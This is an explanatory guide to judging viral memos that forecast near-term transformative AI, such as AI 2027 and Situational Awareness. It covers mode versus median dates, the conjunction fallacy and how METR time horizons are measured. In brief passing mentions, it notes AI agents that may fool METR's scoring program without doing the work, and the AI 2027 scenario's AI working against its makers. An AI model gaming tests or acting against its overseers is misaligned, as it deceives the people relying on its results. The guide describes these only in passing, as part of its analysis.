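# How to Evaluate Memos That Forecast Imminent Transformative AI

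## What these memos are and how they argue

Since 2024, a few long texts about the near future of artificial intelligence have spread well beyond the AI industry. They forecast that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy or society about as much as the industrial revolution did, is only a few years away. The texts are essays, scenarios and, in one case, a fictional investment note, all loosely called "memos" here. Four have drawn especially wide attention and detailed criticism. One appeared in 2024, one in 2025, and two in February 2026.

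### Four memos, four forms

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on a team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. By his account, retold in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he had asked outside experts for comments on a safety document and the company treated that as a leak. He responded by publishing an essay series and starting an investment fund. The series, *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), predicts superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) by the end of the decade, and some form of US government AI project by 2027 or 2028. It runs to 165 pages and about 50,000 words. Within weeks, Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) summarized it in ten takeaways for a general audience and warned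 that much of it was speculation. The series spread as a website and a PDF, so its reach is harder to measure than that of the memos that went viral on social media.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) on April 3, 2025. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems go from stumbling assistants in mid-2025 to superintelligence by the end of 2027. It has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", and draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Daniel Kokotajlo is another former OpenAI researcher, Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, and Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the group's material to make it readable. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI scientists, publicly recommended the scenario but added that nobody has a crystal ball.

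Matt Shumer runs OthersideAI, a startup that makes the writing tool HyperWrite. In February 2026 he posted an essay, "Something Big Is Happening", addressed to friends and family outside the industry. Fortune ran a shortened version on February 11, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026). It compares the moment to February 2020, when most people had not yet grasped how a virus overseas would affect them. Shumer writes that AI already does the technical part of his job and that everyone who works at a screen is next. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reported that the original post had over 60 million views within days, and Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening* gives a reported figure above 80 million.

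The last of the four memos, CitriniResearch's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* (2026), appeared on February 22, 2026, and is written as a market note dated June 30, 2028. In its scenario, AI has pushed US unemployment to 10.2% and caused the S&P 500 share index to fall 38% from its peak, and the note describes in retrospect how this happened. Citrini's founder, James Van Geelen, writes the most popular finance newsletter on Substack and is a former Los Angeles paramedic, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*. eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI* names Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur and investor, as the memo's co-author.

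This memo also seemed to move the stock market. Linas, in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, reports 16 million readers on X, a drop of 821 points in the Dow Jones index, and a 6.6% fall in DoorDash, the delivery company that Citrini had made its main victim. X counts a view whenever a post appears on a screen, so the first figure overstates how many people read the memo to the end. AI-related selloffs had also come in waves for a year, so the memo may not have caused the drops on its own. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests only that the dip may have been the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

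The difference in form affects how much each author has claimed. Aschenbrenner is the easiest to hold to account because he writes in his own voice and shows calculations that readers can redo. Even so, in the closing chapter, *Parting Thoughts*, he calls the series his "single most likely scenario" and expects important parts of it to be wrong.

A dated scenario like *AI 2027* is easy to check afterwards, but until then readers can easily read too much into its dates. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the page explaining that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for AGI, and that their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. A story can also leave out a wide range of uncertainty. *AI 2027* gives only one date for superintelligence, December 2027. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland,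 2025), a technical supplement, gives a median of April 2028 and an 80% interval that runs from June 2027 to after 2100, even though it assumes that a major milestone arrives in March 2027.

Shumer offers testimony about his own week at work. Nobody else can inspect that work, but he invites readers to try the same tools on their own jobs, which is a kind of test.

The fictional report is the hardest of the four to assess. CitriniResearch opens by calling it "a scenario, not a prediction", so strictly speaking no outcome can prove it wrong. But it presents real and invented facts in the same tone. Private equity firms did buy the software company Zendesk for $10.2 billion in 2022, but the Financial Times headline about Zendesk missing its debt covenants, dated September 2027, is invented. Although the story is fictional, its figures for the share of US consumer spending that comes from high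 earners are claims about the present economy and can be checked.

### The basic terms

**AGI**, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people, but the memos define it differently. In his first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner uses at least two definitions. The narrow one is a system that could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and the broad one is a system that could automate basically all jobs that people can do remotely. A system could meet the narrow definition without meeting the broad one, but he thinks the narrow one is enough because automated AI researchers would then solve the rest.

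Kokotajlo and Lifland use a sequence of narrower, much more precisely defined milestones. Their "superhuman coder" must let a company use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. A company with 1,000 researchers could then run 30,000 agents, each taking one hour to do a job that takes its best coder 30 hours.

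An **order of magnitude**, or OOM, is a tenfold change. Two OOMs are a hundredfold change, and half an OOM is roughly a tripling. People who write about AI growth like the unit because it turns multiplication into addition.

**Effective compute** is the computing power used to train a model, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a company trains its next model with ten times the computing power, and its researchers have found methods that get the same result with a third of the computation, effective compute has grown 10 × 3 = 30 times. In OOMs, that is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Aschenbrenner expected about five OOMs, a factor of 100,000, in the four years to the end of 2027.

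Forecasts that use effective compute can give different dates for AGI, mostly because forecasters disagree about how much effective compute AGI needs and how fast it will accumulate. Ajeya Cotra used the unit in a 2020 report and got a median of 2050, according to the history of such forecasts in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

**Doubling time** is how long a growing quantity takes to double. The most important quantity in this debate is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, made it the standard measure. The interview *The most important graph in AI right now* gives an example in which models succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert one hour. Seven months earlier the figure was 30 minutes, and seven months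 before that it was 15. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that doubling every seven months is growth of about 3.3x a year.

Small changes in doubling time make a large difference. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the more recent pace at one doubling every four months. If both trends start at one hour, after two years the seven-month trend reaches about 11 hours and the four-month trend reaches 64.

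**Uplift** is how many times faster people work with AI help than without it. If someone takes ten hours to write a report alone and five with an AI, the uplift is 2x. The scenario text of *AI 2027* applies the idea to a whole research programme and calls it a progress multiplier. Early in the story, OpenBrain has a multiplier of 1.5, meaning it makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without.

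Readers can easily confuse a speedup on one task with a speedup on the whole job. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that their superhuman coder makes the coding part of AI research about 100 times faster, but they credit it with making the research as a whole only five times faster, because researchers would still have to choose experiments and wait for them to run.

### One argument in five links

The four memos differ in form but draw on the same argument. It starts with a measured trend in AI and extends it to a milestone such as AGI. From there, the argument goes, AI speeds up AI research, so each advance makes the next one come faster, and the result is a huge economic change or a catastrophe. It concludes that the reader should act now.

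None of the authors defends every link with equal care.

| Link | Aschenbrenner | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Shumer | CitriniResearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured trend | Argues for it | Argue for it | Cites it, leans on own experience | Assumes it |
| Extension to a milestone | Argues for it | Argue for it | Borrows it from industry insiders | Assumes it |
| AI speeds up AI research | Argues for it | Argue for it, in a supplement | Quotes it | Does without it |
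| Large effects | Argues for them, mostly military | Narrate them | Generalises from his own job | Argues for them |
| Call to act now | Argues for it | Disclaim it | Argues for it at length | Adds it at the close |

Aschenbrenner puts most of his effort into the trend and its extension. He estimates that effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, while the models went from roughly a preschooler's abilities to a smart high-schooler's. He argues that a similar increase in effective compute by 2027, together with "unhobbling" (letting models use tools, remember things and work for longer before answering), should bring models to the level of a PhD or better.

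The compute figures come from published estimates, but the school grades do not come from any measurement, and he concedes that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed". So he mostly assumes that another equal increase in effective compute brings another equal increase in ability. The feedback loop comes afterwards, in the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, where hundreds of millions of AGIs compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. His AGI date could therefore still be right if the loop fails, but his forecast of superintelligence by 2030 would be much less likely.

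*AI 2027* depends on the loop. By its own account, its forecast leans heavily on extending straight lines up to the end of 2026; after that, AI-driven research bends the lines upward and makes everything harder to predict. In the supplement, for example, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that human researchers working alone would most likely need about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. In their simulation, AI speeds up this work by a factor that grows from 5 with the coder to 25 with the researcher, which shortens the four years to about four months.

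That is an argument, and critics can dispute its numbers. In a disclaimer added in December 2025, they admit that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

As for the call to act, Kokotajlo and colleagues explicitly say that the scenario is not a recommendation and that their goal is predictive accuracy. They still show a preference, because they wrote the "slowdown" ending second to depict a more hopeful outcome.

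Shumer starts by recounting how he describes an app in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours, and comes back to finished work that he says is better than his own. This is evidence about programming at one AI startup, but he assumes that what happened to tech workers is about to happen in law, medicine, accounting and other fields. His reason is that AI substitutes for cognitive work in general and so leaves displaced workers no neighbouring field to move into. For the timing he relies on other people, chiefly Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who has predicted that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

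The longer version of *Something Big Is Happening* contains the two links that Fortune's editing removed: METR's doubling trend, and a description of the model GPT-5.3 Codex as "instrumental in creating itself". It mentions both without defending them, and gives far more space to advising readers to pay for the best model, practise for an hour a day, build up savings and be careful with new debt.

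CitriniResearch assumes the AI capabilities that the other memos argue for. It opens by asking what happens if optimism about AI "continues to be right", then argues that the result would be economic damage. In one example, a company that used to spend $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Its total costs have fallen by $15 million, but the people it let go have stopped spending. Like the other memos, this one describes a feedback loop, but the loop runs through company budgets and household spending and hardly involves AI research. Better evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research would therefore barely affect this memo's argument, though it could refute *AI 2027*. According to a summary by the podcast Askwho Casts AI, the memo ends by returning the reader to February 2026, when the crisis is still only a risk to prepare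 for.

Critics divide along much the same lines. Statistical critics examine the data and the curve an author has drawn through them. Technical critics examine the step to AGI and the research loop, as in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* and Lawfare's reply to Aschenbrenner. Economic critics examine the predicted effects, as the trading firm Citadel Securities did in its rebuttal of Citrini, which Lichtenberg (2026) covers in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. Others question the authors' motives, as in *Response to Matt Shumer's 'Something Big Is Happening'* (2026).

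### Who says "doomer"

"Doomer" is an informal and often hostile label for someone who expects advanced AI to bring catastrophe. One social media post from August 2025, in a feed carried by the cryptocurrency exchange OKX, compared doomers to UFO cult leaders who set a new date each time the saucers fail to land.

Some memo writers also reject the label "doomer". Aschenbrenner credits the doomers with seeing AGI coming early, but calls their thinking "ossified" and their proposals unworkable, pointing to claims of 99% odds of doom and calls for an indefinite pause. He is even harsher about the "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible. He calls his own position "AGI realism", which holds that superintelligence is dangerous, that the dangers are manageable, and that America has to get there first. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Situational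 Awareness*, described him at the time as parting ways with the "Yudkowskyans", named after Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer best known for arguing that superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

In the preface, Citrini assures investors that the memo is not "AI doomer fan-fiction". That is right in the narrow sense that the AI in the story never turns on anyone. The economy breaks down even though the AI does what its buyers want.

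The label "doomer" blurs two beliefs that these authors hold separately, that very powerful AI is close and that it will end badly. Aschenbrenner is sure that it is close but hopeful about how it will turn out. Someone else could think that AGI is forty years off and still expect a disaster. The label therefore doesn't help a reader judge whether a memo's dates are any good.

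## Restate the memo as dated claims with probabilities

Before testing a memo's dates, a reader has to work out what the memo claims. The reader can do this by writing each claim about the future on its own line, along with the milestone as the author defines it, the date, the probability, and the kind of statement it is.

Nearly every claim in these memos is one of four kinds. A forecast gives the chance that something happens by a date. A conditional forecast gives that chance assuming something else happens. A scenario describes one possible course of events, and a recommendation says what someone ought to do. The kind determines what counts against the claim. Readers can score a forecast when its date arrives, but a conditional forecast only if its condition came true. A scenario can be useful even if events take another course, and a recommendation may have been good advice even if no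 one followed it.

Memos often give no probability, in which case the entry should be "none given". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to work out how likely Anthropic thought its own prediction was. Some of the company's statements use "we expect", which sounds like more than 50%, and others sound weaker. Redwood's counter-forecast is easier to check. Redwood predicts that by early 2027, AI will perhaps make research engineering at the leading companies about twice as fast, and will succeed more often than not at tasks that take a skilled engineer there a full day.

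The same label can also refer to different milestones. The AI Futures Project keeps a public history of Kokotajlo's median dates for AGI. The November 2020 entry is based on a remark about when the world passes a "point of no return", and the November 2023 entry on when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. These two events could happen years apart.

### The year in the title of AI 2027

*AI 2027* takes its title from the year its authors thought AGI was most likely to arrive, which is their mode. The best-known misreading treats 2027 as their median, the year by which they thought AGI was more likely than not to have arrived. A mode can be much earlier than a median.

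A forecast's most likely year for AGI can be years before its median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 16% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the remaining 43% spread over later years and "never". The most likely year is 2027, though the forecaster thinks there is an 84% chance that AGI arrives in some other year or not at all. The median falls in early 2030, because the probabilities add up to 49% by the end of 2029.

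*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, January 2026) gives Kokotajlo's median for AGI as 2028 and Lifland's as 2031 when the scenario came out. It defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains why the story's timeline is earlier than both medians. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when they started drafting in early 2024. It moved later while they wrote, but they made few changes because moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so the year in the title is partly left over from an early draft.

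In November 2025, Kokotajlo said his date was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". A median around 2030 makes AGI this decade close to a coin flip. Critics and newspapers took his statement as a retreat from 2027, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, announced in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't come this decade. But near-even odds are far from Marcus's own flat statement that AGI "ain't actually coming in 2027".

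The press coverage in January 2026 had more technical errors. The AI Futures Project complained that The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied its authors were once confident of 2027. It also found that The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old mode with the output of a new model run on median parameters. That output is the date the model gives when every input is set to its middle value, and it can differ a good deal from the median of many runs with varied inputs. The project's website also showed Lifland's inputs by default, and the same four papers presented the result as Kokotajlo's view.

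Still, Kokotajlo and Lifland had both moved their medians back, Kokotajlo's from 2028 to the end of 2030 and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. The headlines were right that the dates had moved later, but wrong about the starting point and the size of the change. The project is partly to blame, since it admits that it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. In the comments under a reposted copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, one author says they contacted each publication and that only one replied, denying any error.

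### Scenarios, plans and conditions

CitriniResearch called its memo a scenario and said it was meant to prepare readers for "left tail risks", which are unlikely but very bad outcomes. Many readers still reacted as if it were a forecast. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman compares their reaction to that of listeners to the 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which alarmed thousands of Americans even though the programme occasionally reminded them that it was a drama.

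The label does limit what a critic can fairly say. Pointing out that 10.2% unemployment in June 2028 is unlikely doesn't contradict a memo about unlikely events. A critic can still dispute the memo's conditional claim that spending and share prices would collapse if AI displaced white-collar workers on that scale. A critic can also ask for the missing probability, because a 10% risk and a 0.1% risk call for different preparations.

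Official scenario work deliberately omits probabilities. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, describes five futures that range from slowing progress to a "Take-Off" and treats their likelihoods as out of scope. For the original set, experts voted on a shortlist of 13 combinations and kept the five they judged most diverse and informative. They did not choose them for being probable, so it would be a mistake to assign each a 20% probability. The scenarios also overlap, and they leave out any action by the UK government because officials are meant to test their own policies against them.

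Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call *AI 2040: Plan A* "a recommendation, *not* a prediction". In the story, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, and without their action it would have arrived in 2030. *AI 2040* is the easiest of these documents to misread from its title alone, because a reader who has just seen headlines about slipping dates could take 2040 for the latest revised forecast. Axios' *First look* (2026) correctly presented the plan as a prescription to slow everything down.

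A recommendation can still contain forecasts, and a reader should list them separately. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the plan, helps separate the plan's forecasts from its other parts. The story stipulates that America makes only good decisions. Other countries act in their own interest throughout, so China's agreement is meant to be believable. The estimate that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips is a factual claim that an expert could check today.

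In *Superintelligence soon*, James Pethokoukis (2026), who writes about economic growth, proposes a harsher rule for such texts, adapted from a courtroom doctrine about lying witnesses. Under this rule, readers may treat a whole scenario as absurd if one of its key premises is plainly absurd. That is fair for claims that depend on the premise but too harsh for the rest. For example, the chip estimate is no worse if the plan's triple-digit economic growth turns out to be impossible.

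The project changed the assumption behind its forecasts in August 2026. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and a third forecaster say that from now on their dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier supplements had implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but in practice some of the forecasters had not been allowing for them.

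So readers need to adjust the new dates before using them to plan. The third forecaster gives a 60% chance by January 2030 of an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that regulation or a pause pushes the milestone past that date. The reader's probability is then 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. If governments do step in and the milestone hasn't arrived by January 2030, the outcome won't count for or against the 60% forecast.

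Restated this way, the main claims look less alike than the memos do.

| Source | Milestone and date | Probability given | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Superintelligence by the end of the decade | None; "single most likely scenario" | Forecast |
| *AI 2027*, the story | Superintelligence in December 2027 | None | Scenario |
| Kokotajlo, April 2025 | AGI by 2028 | 50% | Forecast |
| Lifland, April 2025 | AGI by 2031 | 50% | Forecast |
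| Kokotajlo and Lifland, takeoff supplement | Superintelligence by April 2028, if a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 | 50% | Conditional forecast |
| Shumer, relying on Amodei | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone within one to five years | None | Forecast |
| CitriniResearch | 10.2% unemployment in June 2028 | None | Scenario |
| *AI 2040* | Superintelligence delayed to 2040 | None | Recommendation |
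| *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, third forecaster | Automated Coder by January 2030, if development goes as fast as is feasible | 60% | Conditional forecast |

### Why a detailed story feels likely

Taking the story out matters because stories tend to make forecasts seem more likely than they are. Each detail added to a story can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged, because the chance that two things both happen can't exceed the chance of either one. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that people often judge the more detailed version to be more likely, an error they called the conjunction fallacy.

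In one of their experiments, in July 1982, they questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The second estimate was more than three times the first, even though requiring an additional event cannot raise the probability.

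The forecasters also gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a probability of 0.22%, but rated the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices as more likely, at 0.36%. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one version, so nobody could have read "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion".

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that a plausible cause makes people think about how likely the effect would be given the cause, and that this higher figure raises their estimate of the two happening together. Another of their experiments supports this. They asked students whether it was more probable that a Mr. F., picked at random from a health survey, had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. The second can't be more probable than the first, but 58% of the students chose it. When the second option instead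 said that Mr. F. had had a heart attack and an unrelated Mr. G. was over 55, 29% chose it. The causal link between age and heart attacks seems to have produced about half of the errors.

Scenarios consist almost entirely of causal links. In *AI 2027*, China steals the leading company's model, the theft tightens the race, and the race makes it harder to stop when the AI shows signs of working against its makers. Each event makes the next feel natural. But "superintelligence by the end of 2027" must be at least as likely as "China steals a model and there is superintelligence by the end of 2027", even if the longer version reads better.

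Lifland acknowledges this trade-off. He says the team tried to get the most important points right, such as the timing and the degree of government involvement, and filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. He recalls a figure of perhaps 10% or 20% for the specific goals the AI ends up with.

Choosing the most likely option at every step wouldn't have worked either, because the story would be too uneventful. In his example, something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month, so in any given month the most likely outcome is that nothing very strange happens. But if the months are independent, the chance of at least one such event over three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%.

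### When to multiply the steps

One way to estimate the probability of an outcome is to break it into the steps it requires and multiply their probabilities. If there are five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A forecast can therefore be more likely than not to fail even when each step is likely.

But that figure depends on the steps being independent and on there being only one route to the outcome. Suppose success at each step is evidence that AI progress is fast, so that after the first step at 80%, each later one has a 90% chance given the steps before it. The product rises to 0.8 × 0.9⁴, or 52%. If a separate route also reaches the same outcome in a quarter of the cases where this chain breaks, the total is about 64%. If one underlying cause decided all five steps, the chain alone would have an 80% chance.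 Dependence can also lower the total, because rapid early success might frighten governments into slowing AI progress, which would make the later steps less likely.

Yudkowsky calls the misuse of this method the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. By the following March, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put Trump's chances at 74%.

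Yudkowsky finds three errors in arguments of this sort. People estimate each stage without really assuming that the earlier ones succeeded. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also avoid probabilities like 95%, so anyone can push an outcome's estimated probability towards zero by listing more stages. *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, a shorter account, explains the error in this case more carefully. A low initial estimate may have been reasonable, and Silver's clearer mistake was to leave the last stages at 50% even assuming Trump had survived the previous four. Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* likewise attributes the error to ignoring the dependence between stages.

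The name "fallacy" is too strong if it discourages people from multiplying probabilities at all, because the arithmetic is sound when each probability assumes the previous steps. Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) an egregious example. Kaufman replied that his figures were conditional and that he had left out other routes because he thought one was far likelier than the rest. He also asked for evidence that the method gives bad results in practice. One commenter recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgement Project, a large forecasting study, used the method all the time.

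To decide which objection applies, a reader can check whether the outcome could still arrive by its date without a given step. The scenario in *AI 2027* could still reach superintelligence in 2027 without the Chinese theft, so doubts about the theft shouldn't lower anyone's probability for that date. It could not do so without AI that greatly speeds up AI research, so that step's probability belongs in the product. The conjunction objection is right against anyone who believes the whole story because each part sounds plausible, while Yudkowsky's is right against a critic who counts optional details as requirements or estimates each step's probability as though no earlier step had happened.

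Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, makes that second mistake while warning against the first. He supposes that the darker ending needs eight developments, gives each a 5% chance, treats them as independent "for simplicity", and gets 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion. The result is so small mainly because he assumes independence. If the first development has a 5% chance and each of the others has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the answer is about 1%, more than 200 million times larger. Marcus is surely right that the exact ending, which includes bioengineered human-like pets, won't happen, but his calculation gives us very little information about whether superintelligence is near.

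He has a better point about delay. If useful AI research agents arrive late, everything that depends on them arrives late too, and several small delays can add up to years. That is a reason to forecast a later date, but not to give the outcome a probability near zero.

### What writing a scenario is good for

Kokotajlo and colleagues defend scenarios by comparing them to war games. They call predicting how superhuman AI in 2027 would go an "impossible task", like predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, but they think it is worth attempting for the same reason that the US military games out a conflict over Taiwan. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* develops the comparison. It argues that a general who proposes an invasion should have to say which troops land where, what they do next and how the enemy might respond, because weak points are harder to see in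 a vague plan.

Some evidence suggests that the exercise changes the views of the people who do it. In a draft of the story that became *AI 2040*, the United States and China agreed to a pause. The writers then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist yet, so they added a crash programme to build it, and they say this changed their policy priorities. With *AI 2027*, they tried to write a good ending in which a slowdown of two or three months was *not* enough to make the AI safe. They couldn't find one that seemed realistic, and so learned how much their hopeful ending relied on luck.

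Marcus argues that the effect on readers is different. He calls *AI 2027* "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and says it relies on narrative technique where it should rely on forecasting. In his view, the successive AI systems get more impressive without any real explanation of how anyone builds them, and the scene moves to the President's briefing when the technical detail runs out. He also objects that *AI 2027* gives no probabilities for other scenarios.

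His own review shows that he is only partly right on that last point. He praises an appendix for "a decent argument" that superhuman coding *could* come in 2027, and notes that only one of its forecasts gives that even a 50% chance. So the appendix did include probabilities, but few of the story's readers will have studied it. The AI Futures Project concedes much of this. It says that a scenario can't show which parts its authors are sure of, that "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" would be awkward to write, and that writing out a future in detail can make its authors think it more likely.

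The war-game comparison only partly defends *AI 2027*. A general can learn from a war game over Taiwan where the plans fail without treating the game's date as the likely date of the war. But *AI 2027* invites readers to take its date seriously, since its stated goal is predictive accuracy. Lifland also says that the team chose the form partly because a scenario "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. That makes a scenario a good way to get people to think about a possibility, but the same effect made professional forecasters in Istanbul triple their estimate.

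## Check what the capability measurements measure

The memos cite METR's time horizon more than any other measured trend. The AI Futures Project has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes that line and argues that the test reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. To judge between these two views, a reader has to know what METR counts.

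### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks that a program can score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long.

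The testers generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that they may search the web but may not use AI assistants, except on a set of machine-learning research tasks called RE-Bench. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead.

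The AI then attempts each task six times. METR connects it to software that lets it run programs and work through many steps, and limits its time and how much text it can produce. Reviewers check suspicious runs by hand, in case the AI fooled the scoring program without doing the work.

Next, METR fits a curve for each AI that predicts its chance of success, p, from the human time, t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

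The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable AI has a higher α, and β sets how much the odds fall each time the task length doubles. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the odds are even, t = 2^(α/β).

Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of four hours, and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles (β is then about 0.69). Its odds are 1 to 1 on a four-hour task, 2 to 1 on a two-hour task and 4 to 1 on a one-hour task. Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80% chance, so its 80% horizon is one hour.

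Real curves are often flatter, which puts the two horizons further apart. METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from about the same time, had a 50% horizon of just under three hours and an 80% horizon of 32 minutes. Anthropic's model was therefore far ahead at 50% success but slightly behind at 80%.

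### What a time horizon does not mean

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a human, not how long the AI works on its own. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks, not as one 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

The 50% is also easy to misread as the agent's chance of success on each task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian find the same pattern across the whole data set. If repeated runs on the same task were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures, but the actual share is 83%.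 So running the agent again on a task it has failed often won't help.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that a graph built on it does not address reliability. He is right, at least for jobs where checking the work takes nearly as much effort as doing it. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend at higher success rates to look similar because the 50% and 80% trends are similar, but nobody has measured it.

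The human times may be too high or too low. METR says that its two-hour tasks are best thought of as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would be quicker, so the times probably overstate how long an expert would need on the job. But METR also drops failed attempts from the average, which may lower the times if the people who struggle most are the ones who give up.

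Witkin mainly objects that the tasks are unrealistic, and he takes much of his evidence from METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones. A program can score every task, none involves other agents, and very few carry a penalty for mistakes. METR also found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when it judges the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

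A horizon can also understate what an AI can do. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written in early 2026, a METR staff member cites agents that had written a web browser or a C compiler, or moved a huge game to a new system. These jobs would take a person weeks or months, and the agents did them better than you would expect from a naive reading of their measured horizons. But all of these jobs were very well specified, and agents are strongest on jobs like that.

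### METR's update of November 2026

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But it had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and used estimated times for the rest.

That wasn't enough. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The upper limit has to come from tasks that the model fails, and this model failed too few. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* shows that it solved 98% of the 82 shortest tasks, so more than a third of the suite added almost no information about it. In May, METR published a figure for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its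 measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

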